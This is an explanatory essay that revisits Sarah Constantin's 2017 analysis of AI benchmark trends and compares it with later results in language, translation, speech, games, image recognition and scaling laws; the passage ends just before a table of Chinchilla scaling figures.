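# Sarah Constantin's 2017 essay "Performance Trends in AI" and the progress that followed

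## What did the essay claim, and how did it measure progress?

Sarah Constantin published *Performance Trends in AI*, an essay on how fast artificial intelligence had been improving, on the blog Otium in January 2017. She has a PhD in mathematics from Yale (2015) and has worked in data science and machine learning at companies including Palantir and Recursion Pharmaceuticals. For the essay, she charted published scores on games, images, speech, translation and language tasks over time, and asked how much deep learning had contributed.

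Deep learning had produced two much-publicised results the previous year. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’*, put the live internet audience in the tens of millions. Later that year Google released a new version of its translation tool that ran on neural networks.

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, whose weights are adjusted during training on data. To see whether it had changed the pace of progress, Constantin used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare systems over time. The best-known benchmark in image recognition is ImageNet. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that, from 2010, every group in the annual ImageNet competition trained on the same 1.2 million or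 so labelled images, in 1,000 categories, and was tested on the same held-out images.

The trendline is the path that earlier results on a measure would predict if continued, and a discontinuity is a result well above it. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, measures the size of a discontinuity by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. For example, the Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and publishes their Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength on which a 400-point lead means an expected score ten times the opponent's. The top rating had risen by about 57 points a year since 1984, then jumped 303 points, from 2,935 at the end of 2007 to 3,238 a year later. That jump equals a little over five years of progress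 at the earlier rate. Constantin used a less formal method, reading jumps off the charts without giving their sizes in years.

### Findings by domain

Performance jumped clearly in two fields. Image recognition jumped in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's group won the ImageNet competition with a deep network. Constantin wrote that progress then levelled off, but she later withdrew that claim. Speech recognition jumped in 2011. It is usually measured by word error rate, the number of word mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. On conversational speech, the error rate had been levelling off well above 10% until researchers combined deep networks with hidden Markov models, an older statistical technique for sequences. By 2016 Microsoft had reached 6.3% on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded phone conversations. Constantin judged that speech recognition was still far from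 human accuracy and was improving at a steady rate.

She found no such break in strategy games. Chess programs using tree search, which works through possible sequences of moves, had improved at a roughly steady rate. The one visible jump, in 2008, coincided with a move to faster hardware. The only deep learning chess engine she discussed, Matthew Lai's Giraffe of 2015, was rated 2,412, about the level of late-1990s engines. She added that engines of this type might well improve with tuning.

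Progress in Go was harder to interpret, because AlphaGo was much stronger than earlier programs such as Crazy Stone and Pachi but also used much more hardware and data. Its largest version ran on 280 graphics processors (GPUs) and 1,920 ordinary processors, and extra hardware alone raised the program's Elo rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000. Constantin followed Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who had argued that the result was not very surprising given the hardware, data and effort. But hardware probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since Google Research's *AlphaGo* reports that a version on a single machine won all but one of 500 games against the leading Go programs.

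For language tasks, Constantin took her figures from an Association for Computational Linguistics wiki. Accuracy on SAT analogy questions had risen roughly linearly to the level of the average US college applicant. Question answering had improved steadily, with a jump around 2006, and the neural networks that arrived in 2014 did not do much better than the best models of 2013. In paraphrase identification, where a system decides whether one passage restates another, the top performer used matrix factorisation, not deep learning. These results are weaker evidence against a jump from deep learning than they appear, because none of the SAT systems used it, so that series cannot show whether it would have beaten the trendline.

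Constantin reached no firm conclusion about progress in translation or arcade games. Translation researchers commonly use BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the overlap of words and phrases with a human reference translation. Google's neural system scored 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German. For comparison, she had mainly the OpenMT contests, where the top Arabic-to-English score fell from 0.48 in 2008 to about 0.40 in 2012, while the top Chinese-to-English score rose from 0.30 to 0.32. These figures cover different language pairs and contests, and Constantin concluded that it was unclear whether neural networks improved BLEU scores at all.

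*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) compared older and newer systems on the same test sentences, with BLEU multiplied by 100. Phrase-based systems, the older technology, scored 37.0 for French and 20.7 for German. Google's best combinations of eight neural networks scored 41.16 and 26.30, and single networks also beat the older systems. Neural networks therefore raised BLEU on that test, but one before-and-after comparison does not establish a trend. The paper also supports Constantin's caution about the metric. An extra round of training raised the French score from 40.35 to 41.16, but human raters, scoring from 0 to 6, gave the translations 4.46 before it and 4.44 after. They gave the phrase-based system 3.87 and human translators 4.82.

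For Atari games, the essay measured performance as (computer score − random-play score) ÷ (human score − random-play score), so a score of 1 means the computer played as well as a professional playtester. DeepMind's learning program had scored above 1 on many games. Constantin had no results from before deep learning for comparison, so she had no trendline.

Constantin reported a jump in only two of her six domains, so "deep learning gave a one-off jump, then progress was linear" is too simple a summary of the essay. Whether progress counts as "linear" also depends on the scale, and two of her statements about games seem to contradict each other as a result.

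### Sensory data, symbols and general AI

Based on this uneven pattern, Constantin suggested that deep learning may work best on sensory data, such as images and sound, and less well on symbols. She labelled this hypothesis speculative. Her reason was that convolutional networks, which are used for image recognition, seemed to her to mimic the structure of the brain's sensory cortex. She thought arcade games might be more like the work of the motor cortex, in which case she would expect similar methods to do well in robotics.

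She also looked at videos of trained programs playing Breakout and Pong. The Breakout program had found the best strategy, tunneling through the bricks and bouncing the ball behind the wall. But it moved its bar in jerks instead of waiting where the ball would land, as a player who understood the law of reflection would. Constantin called this learning "creative" but not "conceptual", and wondered whether people do things with concepts and principles that the algorithms of the time could not. The videos are weak evidence for that, because a program loses no points for jerky movement as long as it still reaches the ball.

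Constantin agreed with Brundage that progress so far consisted of general approaches for building narrow systems. She knew of no empirical evidence that "today's deep learning algorithms are headed for general AI in the near future". The jumps in performance on images and speech were the most suggestive evidence she had, but she could not tell whether they went beyond what extra processing power would have produced anyway. She also could not find any estimates of how well systems generalised from one domain to another, or whether that was improving.

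Constantin was judging the evidence available in January 2017, and she gave no date or probability for general AI. She left open whether deep learning could become general-purpose, which she called perhaps a more theoretical question. She returned to it in a follow-up essay on strong AI, by which she meant AI with general cognitive ability at or above the human level.

### Elo ratings and the word "linear"

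Constantin wrote that in games, exponential growth in data and computing power yields exponential improvement in raw performance. Later in the essay, she wrote that exponential growth in hardware yields only roughly linear growth in Elo rating. The formula she gave shows why both statements can be true.

If each player has a quantity Q = 10^(E/400), where E is their Elo rating, then the ratio of player A's expected score to player B's is Q_A/Q_B = 10^((E_A − E_B)/400). A rating lead of 100 points gives odds of 1.78 to 1, or an expected 64% of the available score. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. Adding a fixed number of points to a player's rating always multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

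Now assume, purely for illustration, that each doubling of hardware adds 60 points, and let the improved program play its original version.

| Doublings | Hardware | Elo gain | Odds against the original | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2× | 60 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| 5 | 32× | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 1,024× | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

Each time hardware doubles, the program's odds are multiplied by a constant factor and its Elo rating rises by a constant amount. If hardware doubles at regular intervals, the odds grow exponentially over time and the rating grows linearly.

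Constantin's summary of the games data, "you get out what you put in", still somewhat overstates the returns. In the table, multiplying the hardware by 1,024 multiplies the odds by only 32, the square root. For the odds to keep pace with the hardware, each doubling would have to add about 120 Elo points. Chess programs seem to have gained far less. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) reproduces Katja Grace's 2013 estimates that chess programs gained around 50 points a year over four decades, with roughly half the gain coming from hardware. If hardware doubled every 18 months, it contributed fewer than 40 points per doubling. Grace also found that in Go each further doubling added fewer points than the last. When that happens, the odds no longer grow exponentially with each doubling. Constantin allowed for this, writing that AlphaGo's returns might be "even sublinear" in Elo.

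The last column of the table flattens because an expected score cannot exceed 100%. Someone who charted only that column would think the program was nearing its limit, even though every doubling added the same 60 points.

### The correction on image recognition

Constantin's essay says that improvements on ImageNet flattened out as systems approached or surpassed human accuracy. After readers objected, she added a note at the top saying that this was wrong, but left the original wording in place. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains in raw accuracy must shrink near the top however well the field is doing. She wrote that ImageNet performance, measured as the negative logarithm of the error rate, rose roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, with a discontinuity in 2012.

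Negative log error rises by the same amount each time the error rate halves, and with base 2 logarithms that amount is one unit. For the ImageNet winners, used here as an example, the error rate is the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a system's five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the rates for 2010 to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives the later ones. The other columns are calculated from these rates.

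| Year | Error | Accuracy | Accuracy points gained per year | −log₂(error) | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | | 1.83 | |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 83.6% | 5.9 | 2.61 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 4.9 | 3.90 | 0.65 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 96.4% | 3.1 | 4.81 | 0.91 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 97.8% | 0.7 | 5.47 | 0.33 |

Progress slows at every step when measured in accuracy points, but when measured in halvings of the error rate it speeds up until 2015, when a gain of 3.1 points removed nearly half of the remaining errors. It then slows by this measure too, but the 2017 result came after the essay. Constantin's correction therefore holds for the period she was writing about, if "roughly linear" is read loosely.

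The size of the 2012 jump also depends on the scale used to measure error. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet, the network Hinton's group entered, made a gain equal to three years of progress at the earlier rate in raw error, four in log error and six in the inverse of the error rate. The trendlines behind these estimates are uncertain because the competition had run for only two years by then.

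Progress on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, was levelling off even when measured in log error. By Constantin's figures, the best error rate fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to about 0.4% within five years, then took much longer to halve again, to 0.21%. Steady progress in log error would have halved the error rate at regular intervals.

Constantin's February 2017 post *more on progress in image recognition* charted six image benchmarks by negative log error. All showed a positive trend, except possibly MNIST, and some trends were clearly linear. She noted the similarity to Elo ratings in chess and Go, and concluded that more computing power and more data should keep bringing steady gains in narrow AI, "at least for a while". This is about as close as she came to a forecast, and she gave no number or date.

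In the same post she described the returns to additional GPUs as more or less constant. Like "linear", this description needs careful reading. If computing power grows exponentially and log error improves linearly, the gain is constant for each doubling of computing power. Going from 512 GPUs to 1,024 then yields about the same gain as going from one to two, so each additional GPU adds less than the one before.

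### Felten's chess argument

In a January 2018 post about superintelligence on the blog Freedom to Tinker, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten used the chess record to argue against the "intelligence explosion". This is I. J. Good's idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design still better machines, which would do the same in turn. Felten credited his chess graph to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The foundation's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) had merged data from Constantin's essay with the Swedish chess ratings and several other collections.

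Felten observed that the top Elo rating had risen in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like chess in this respect, exponential gains in a designer's intelligence bring only linear gains in its output. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and by time T it has reached something like T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth and not an explosion. Felten found it very plausible that machine design behaves this way, though he did not claim to know it, and he thought that believers in an explosion had the burden of showing otherwise.

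Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Felten accepted the arithmetic in *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He defined an "ExpElo" rating, the exponential of the Elo rating, which predicts the same results from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. Chess progress is exponential in ExpElo, but anyone can rescale any growing measure this way, or in the opposite direction with a logarithm. Felten argued that the question is which measure is most natural for the task. He chose Elo for chess because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation uses it to divide players into classes that are each 200 points wide.

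That is a reasonable case for using Elo to classify human players, but its implications for machines that design machines are less clear. Exponentiating Felten's own result turns T log T into T to the power T, which grows faster than any exponential. The process is the same in either unit, so the shape of the curve alone cannot show whether there would be an explosion. Answering that requires knowing how a given gain in ability changes the speed of further design work, which chess ratings don't measure.

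One commenter, Sami Liedes, went further and argued that we can only order players from worse to better, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably correct for chess, but replied that image recognition has a clear natural measure in the error rate. Constantin's experience counts against his reply, because she had seen a slowdown in raw accuracy, which is 100% minus the error rate, and it disappeared when she used log error.

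Newer measures have the same difficulty. A later forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, discusses the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a human. If capability were linear in time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it.

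Felten's reply also pointed out that both Elo and ExpElo have a highest possible rating, because no program can play better than perfectly. Research by Ken Regan suggested to him that the maximum Elo rating is around 3,600. Stockfish, the best program on his graph, was at about 3,400, and he thought that AlphaZero, DeepMind's new self-taught program, might be at about 3,500. If ratings kept rising at the historical rate of 50 points a year, he expected them to level off within a few years.

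## What happened after 2017 on the tasks the essay examined?

Constantin's account held up longest in chess and shortest in language. In January 2017 she found no clear sign that deep learning beat the trendline on language tasks. By 2020 deep learning had produced a jump on one of the language benchmarks she examined that was about twice as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the 2012 jump in image recognition.

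| Field | Constantin's reading, January 2017 | Later results | How the reading fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Steady progress, no jump from deep learning | Large jumps from about 2018 | Mostly right about the past, soon overtaken |
| Translation | Unclear whether neural networks helped | Clear gains by mid-2017 | Settled in favour of neural networks |
| Speech | Jump in 2011, still far from human accuracy | Error rate below that of human transcribers by 2021 | Out of date on the main benchmark, fair for harder speech |
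| Chess and Go | No clear jump, strength follows hardware | Self-taught programs took the lead in 2017 | Good for chess, doubtful for Go |
| Atari | No earlier trend to compare with | Above the human tester on all 57 games by 2020 | Nothing to test |
| Images | Clear jump in 2012 | A later estimate of three to six years of progress | Holds, unless a jump must exceed ten years |

### Language

In the SAT analogies task, a program gets a pair of words, such as "mason" and "stone", and must choose which of five other pairs has the same relation. Constantin described progress as roughly linear, but according to ACL Wiki's *SAT Analogy Questions (State of the art)*, the best program scored 56.1% in 2006 and the best score was still 56.1% in 2017. The human score of 57%, for the average college applicant, is uncertain because Turney (2006), in *Similarity of Semantic Relations*, took it from verbal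 SAT questions in general and assumed that his 374 analogies were about as hard.

A new network design and a new way of training on text ended the stall. The design is the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, presented in June 2017. Recurrent networks, the leading design for translation until then, process a sentence one word at a time, so each step has to wait for the one before. A transformer handles all the words of a training sentence at once:

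1. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector (512 numbers in the base version). It adds numbers that encode the token's position.
2. From each token's vector it computes three more, called the query, the key and the value, using matrices learned in training.
3. It multiplies one token's query with the key of every token, which gives a score for each pair. It scales the scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1.
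4. The token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

The formula for this is Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V, where d_k is the length of a key. For example, in "the bank raised its interest rate", a trained model might give "interest" a large weight when it updates "bank", so that the new vector reflects the financial meaning of "bank" rather than the side of a river. The base model runs eight of these operations side by side in each layer and stacks six layers. Any two words are one step apart, however long the sentence, and graphics processors can do the computation in parallel.

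The new training method, pretraining, needs no human labels because the correct answers are already in the text. The training program hides a word, or stops before the next one, and the model gives a probability to every word that could go there. The program then adjusts the weights to make the correct word more probable, and repeats this over billions of words. Researchers can then fine-tune the model on a small labelled set for one task, as they did with Google's BERT (2018) and Facebook's RoBERTa (2019). Alternatively, they can leave the weights unchanged and put a few solved examples in the model's input, which is called few-shot prompting.

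*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's transformer with 175 billion weights, got 65.2% of the SAT analogies right with few-shot prompting. It scored 59.1% with one example and 53.7% with none. The few-shot score passed the estimated score of the average applicant without any fine-tuning on analogies. It also beat the old record by nine points, a gap that chance would not easily explain on 374 questions. The full model did over 10% better than a version with 13 billion weights. The record had been flat for 14 years, so there is no earlier rate of improvement for converting the gain into years of progress.

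By 2023 the best scores were a little higher. *Solving Hard Analogy Questions with Relation Embedding Chains* (2023) reports 70.3% for GPT-4 and 73.6% for RelBERT, a much smaller model built on RoBERTa and specialised in relations between words. GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training. Both scores are below the 81.5% that groups of people reached by voting, and both are too old to be a good guide to current models.

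Constantin read the question-answering table correctly. The task is to rank candidate sentences by whether they answer a question. The score, mean average precision, is 1 when every correct sentence is at the top. In ACL Wiki's *Question Answering (State of the art)*, the best result is 0.709 for 2013 and 0.711 for 2014, the year the first neural network appears in the table. By 2016, though, neural networks had reached 0.780, with scores improving at about twice the earlier rate.

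The best score then rose from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.950 in 2020, when researchers used RoBERTa. In the raw score, that was about three years more progress than the 2013 to 2019 trend predicted for one year. Measured by the logarithm of the remaining shortfall from a perfect score, it was between eight and nine years more. These estimates are rough because the test has only 100 questions. The trend also has little room left to continue.

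The paraphrase series ends earlier. ACL Wiki's *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)* has no entries after 2016, and the 2013 matrix factorisation method still has the highest accuracy there, at 80.4%. The results site Wizwand lists RoBERTa at 89.5% on the same collection of sentence pairs. If that figure is comparable, pretraining removed almost half of the remaining errors, but a single figure from an aggregator is weak evidence.

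Three small benchmarks could be unrepresentative. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compiles results from 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. In language, improvements on the previous best were modest until 2018, and large ones clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. This fits both Constantin's reading of the years before 2017 and a jump soon after. From 2019, many language benchmarks had no new records, partly because models were close to the maximum score and partly because researchers had stopped using them.

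### Translation

Constantin could not tell whether neural networks raised BLEU scores for machine translation. Google's 2016 comparison had already shown that they did, and the transformer soon raised scores further. Vaswani and colleagues reported 28.4 for English to German, up from 26.36 for the best earlier combination of networks. For English to French, the transformer scored 41.8, up from the earlier best of 41.29.

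The transformer made these gains with less computation than Google's 2016 combination of networks, which had needed about eight times as much to train for German and almost 50 times as much for French. The transformer trained in three and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The German result is therefore good evidence of a better method. The French gain of half a point is less convincing, because human raters had seen no improvement when Google's system gained 0.8 points.

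The BLEU trend can't be extended to the present. In 2022 the organisers of the metrics task at WMT, the field's annual evaluation, advised researchers to stop using BLEU because newer measures agreed better with human judgement. Large language models (LLMs), large neural networks trained to predict text, have also overtaken many dedicated machine translation (MT) systems. In WMT's 2024 evaluation, the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first or joint first in nine of eleven language pairs. The organisers nevertheless subtitled their report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

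### Speech

The essay gave 6.3% as the best word error rate on Switchboard and called speech recognition "far away from human accuracy". But three months earlier, Constellation Research's *Microsoft Claims to Have Reached Human Parity for Speech Recognition* (October 2016) had reported that Microsoft reached 5.9%, about the same as professional transcribers.

Microsoft had measured human accuracy by adding the test recordings, without comment, to the weekly batch that its transcription contractor handled. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it. In the revised version of *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) put the human error rate at 5.9% and their system's at 5.8%. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.3% and 11.0%.

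IBM disputed the claim two months after the essay. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three people transcribe the recordings and a fourth check their work. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's system. They pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, which makes the test easier for a machine. They called human parity on CallHome "a distant dream". So Constantin was wrong about Switchboard, where the gap was less than one percentage point when she wrote, but her view was defensible for more casual speech.

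Speech recognition systems closed both gaps within a few years. Microsoft's next system, described in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017), matched the 5.1%. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (2021), IBM reported 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, but warned that its researchers had tuned the system on these same recordings.

By then, many of the remaining errors were mistakes in the reference transcripts. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues had a linguist correct the transcripts and also changed some scoring rules. The error rate of IBM's system fell to 2.3%, while two paid human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%. An apparent slowdown on Switchboard after 2016 is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown in speech recognition itself.

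Speech recognition took longer to improve in harder conditions. In January 2017, Miles Brundage forecast with 60% confidence that machines would beat humans on most speech benchmarks by the end of the year. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he marked this as false because noise, accents and overlapping speakers still caused trouble. Researchers now compare systems on a wider range of recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) covered 86 models by March 2026, some of which use an LLM to turn the processed sound into text. Pretraining on text is therefore now used in one of the sensory tasks that Constantin contrasted with language.

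### Games

Constantin thought deep learning chess engines might well improve with tuning. Eleven months later DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which started from the rules of chess and used no human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search uses both to look ahead and produces better move probabilities than the network alone. The program plays complete games against itself this way, almost at random at first. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and the actual results. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better games for training.

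AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a match against Stockfish 8, then a leading conventional chess program. That is 64% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo. Stockfish 8 was a year old, and chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so AlphaZero was roughly one year ahead of the trend. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the training games, so this modest jump in playing strength took a great deal of computing power. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) also finds no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in the Swedish chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, though those ratings never included AlphaZero.

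In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network of a type first used in Japanese chess. Until then, the program had evaluated positions with a hand-written formula that gave points for things like king safety and pawn structure. A move changes only a few pieces, so the program can update the network's first layer instead of recalculating it, which makes the network fast enough for ordinary processors. In the developers' tests, the network added roughly 80 to 100 Elo points on the same hardware, or about two years of progress from a better method alone.

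The evidence against a pure hardware explanation is stronger in Go. Constantin had emphasised how much hardware AlphaGo used. In October 2017, less than two years after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught program that beat the version Lee had faced by 100 games to none. DeepMind rated the new program at 5,185 Elo, against 3,739 for the older one, although it played on four specialised chips instead of 48. Training it still took a lot of computing power.

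On Atari games, by contrast, much of the progress came from greater computing power. Brundage had extrapolated the trend in the median score across several dozen games, where 100% is the level of the human tester. The best result in 2016 was about 150%, and he gave an 80% chance that the best at the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500%. A DeepMind system called Ape-X reached 434%, as he had forecast. But the Atari researcher Marc Bellemare told him that Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best system with resources comparable to those of 2016, Rainbow, reached only 223%.

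In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the human tester on all 57 games in the standard set. It trains a family of strategies and learns which to use at each stage. Some strategies are rewarded only for points, and others also for reaching unfamiliar situations. This let Agent57 outscore the tester even on games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that random play almost never finds one. It needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the human score on its slowest game, while Rainbow had trained on 200 million frames per game.

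Each of Brundage's forecasts named an outcome, a date and a probability, which Constantin's essay would also have needed for anyone to score it as a prediction. He graded his forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. His 80% forecast on Atari came true and added 0.04 to the total, while his 70% forecast of superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge in 2017 failed and added 0.49.

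Seven of his eleven forecasts came true, and he reported a score of 0.22. That score includes a subsidiary forecast he had said he would leave out, and without it the score is 0.21. Either way, he did only slightly better than chance. Whenever he was wrong, he had overestimated progress, and he did best where he had extrapolated a measured trend.

### Images

Constantin wrote that deep learning was "clearly" a discontinuous advance in image recognition. AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet, the winning network of 2012, was not a discontinuity of more than ten years' progress. The two statements are compatible because Constantin meant a visible break in the chart, while AI Impacts was checking whether the break passed that threshold.

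The winning error rates were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. The size of AlexNet's jump, in years of progress, is its improvement over the 2011 winner divided by the improvement from 2010 to 2011, minus the one year that had passed.

| Scale | Gain, 2010–11 | Gain, 2011–12 | Jump | 2012 error rate needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 years | Below zero |
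| −log₂(error) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 years | 9.7% |
| 1 ÷ error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 years | 13.3% |

These figures, when rounded, match AI Impacts' published estimates. On the first scale, no system could have passed the threshold, because even a perfect one would have fallen just short of a ten-year jump. AI Impacts considers the other two scales more plausible, since halving a 2% error rate is harder than going from 50% to 49%. AlexNet could have passed the threshold on those scales but did not.

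The threshold comes from a study of technologies with much longer histories. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress and large if it equals at least a hundred, and its examples include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. A five-year jump is minor by that standard, but it is a lot in a field with a new competition every year.

The trend is also uncertain because it rests on only two earlier results. If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point lower, the jump in raw error would have been one and a half years instead of three. If it had been one point higher, the jump would have been more than six years.

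Comparing error rates directly, without a trend, gives better support for "clearly". In 2012, AlexNet mislabelled about a sixth of the images. Every team not using it that year mislabelled at least a quarter of the same images, and every team in 2010 and 2011 had also mislabelled at least a quarter.

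## Did progress speed up, and did deep learning become general?

In February 2017 Constantin took up the question her January essay had left open, whether deep learning could become general-purpose. The follow-up, *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, argues that scaling up existing methods and modifying them bit by bit would not be enough. If strong AI arrived within a hundred years or so, she expected the cause to be a conceptual breakthrough. Her argument has four steps:

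1. People reason about "all" and "some". "All men are mortal" covers people nobody has met, which no list of statements about Socrates and Plato can do. Logicians call this predicate logic.
2. Such statements need concepts. Constantin contrasted these with percepts, which are clusters of similar data points, such as images that resemble a stick figure. A concept like "man" has to survive a change in the raw data, for example from 64×64-pixel images to 128×128.
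3. Nobody knew how to assign probabilities to statements about "all" and "some" in a general and consistent way. She regarded neural networks as simplified probabilistic models, so she thought nobody knew how to do it with them either.
4. Networks were unlikely to find concepts unaided. Convolutional networks work well on images partly because their designers understood something about vision, and she suspected that learning concepts would take similar understanding.

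She supported the last step with an analogy from biology, where bigger drug-screening programmes have not reliably produced more successful drugs. She also allowed that strong AI was possible in principle, and that neural networks might be a restricted case in which the probability problem is easier.

Constantin's argument is weakest where it moves from what researchers understand to what networks can learn. Training can find a solution that nobody knows how to design, as Constantin granted. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether networks find concepts unaided, which researchers can check by looking inside them.

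### Two tests of the argument

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained a second network to break the model's internal activity down into millions of "features", each active for only some inputs. Although they had trained the second network only on text, one feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When they forced this feature's activity far above its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

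This is evidence against the claim that networks were unlikely to find concepts on their own. No engineer designed the feature, and it persists through a much bigger change in the raw data than a different image resolution. But the bridge is a single object, so a feature for it does not show that the model can reason about every member of a category.

A mathematical proof is better evidence on that point. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, followed a day later. The conjecture has the logical form that concerned Constantin, since it states that for every small margin there is a constant that works for all starting waves.

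The proof is relevant to the claim about "all" and "some" because it shows that researchers could build a system that reasons with statements containing these words, even though they may still lack a general theory of probability for them. But mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check the answers, and one theorem is only weak evidence of ability elsewhere.

### Breakthrough or scaling?

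Constantin defined major and minor advances by example. The major ones were neural networks (1957) and backpropagation, the method for working out how each weight should change to reduce the error, which she first dated to 1986 and then corrected to 1974. The minor ones were types of network, including LSTMs (recurrent networks with a form of memory, 1997), convolutional networks (1998) and neural Turing machines (2016). She thought strong AI was very unlikely to arrive without even minor advances.

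By that list, the transformer is a minor advance because it is a new type of network. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is harder to classify. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a program checks the answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Reinforcement learning was well established by 2017, and DeepMind's Atari program had already used it, so this looks more like a new use of known methods than a breakthrough. Neither advance gave researchers the understanding of concepts that Constantin thought they would need.

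A minor advance can still have large effects. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and compared the computing power each needed to reach the same performance. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the largest amounts of computing power used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. Most of the later refinements they tested gave the same modest benefit at every model size.

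The transformer is therefore a better design whose advantage grows with scale, so a breakthrough and scaling are not mutually exclusive explanations. The large figures are uncertain because the biggest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights.

### Scaling laws

In January 2017 Constantin wrote that deep learning matters because it turns "Moore's Law into corresponding performance improvements" for a wide class of problems. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Scaling laws later made her idea precise for language, the field where she had found no jump in performance.

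These formulas predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text. A loss of 1.92 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 15%.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, so halving the loss would take 20 doublings, about a million times as much compute. The network's proportions, such as the ratio of its depth to its width, made little difference over a wide range.

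Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that separates size from data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The A term is the penalty for a finite model, and the B term the penalty for finite training. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives their constants precisely as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

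The table applies these constants to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, and to two larger hypothetical models. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so multiplying both N and D by 3.16 multiplies the computing power needed by ten.

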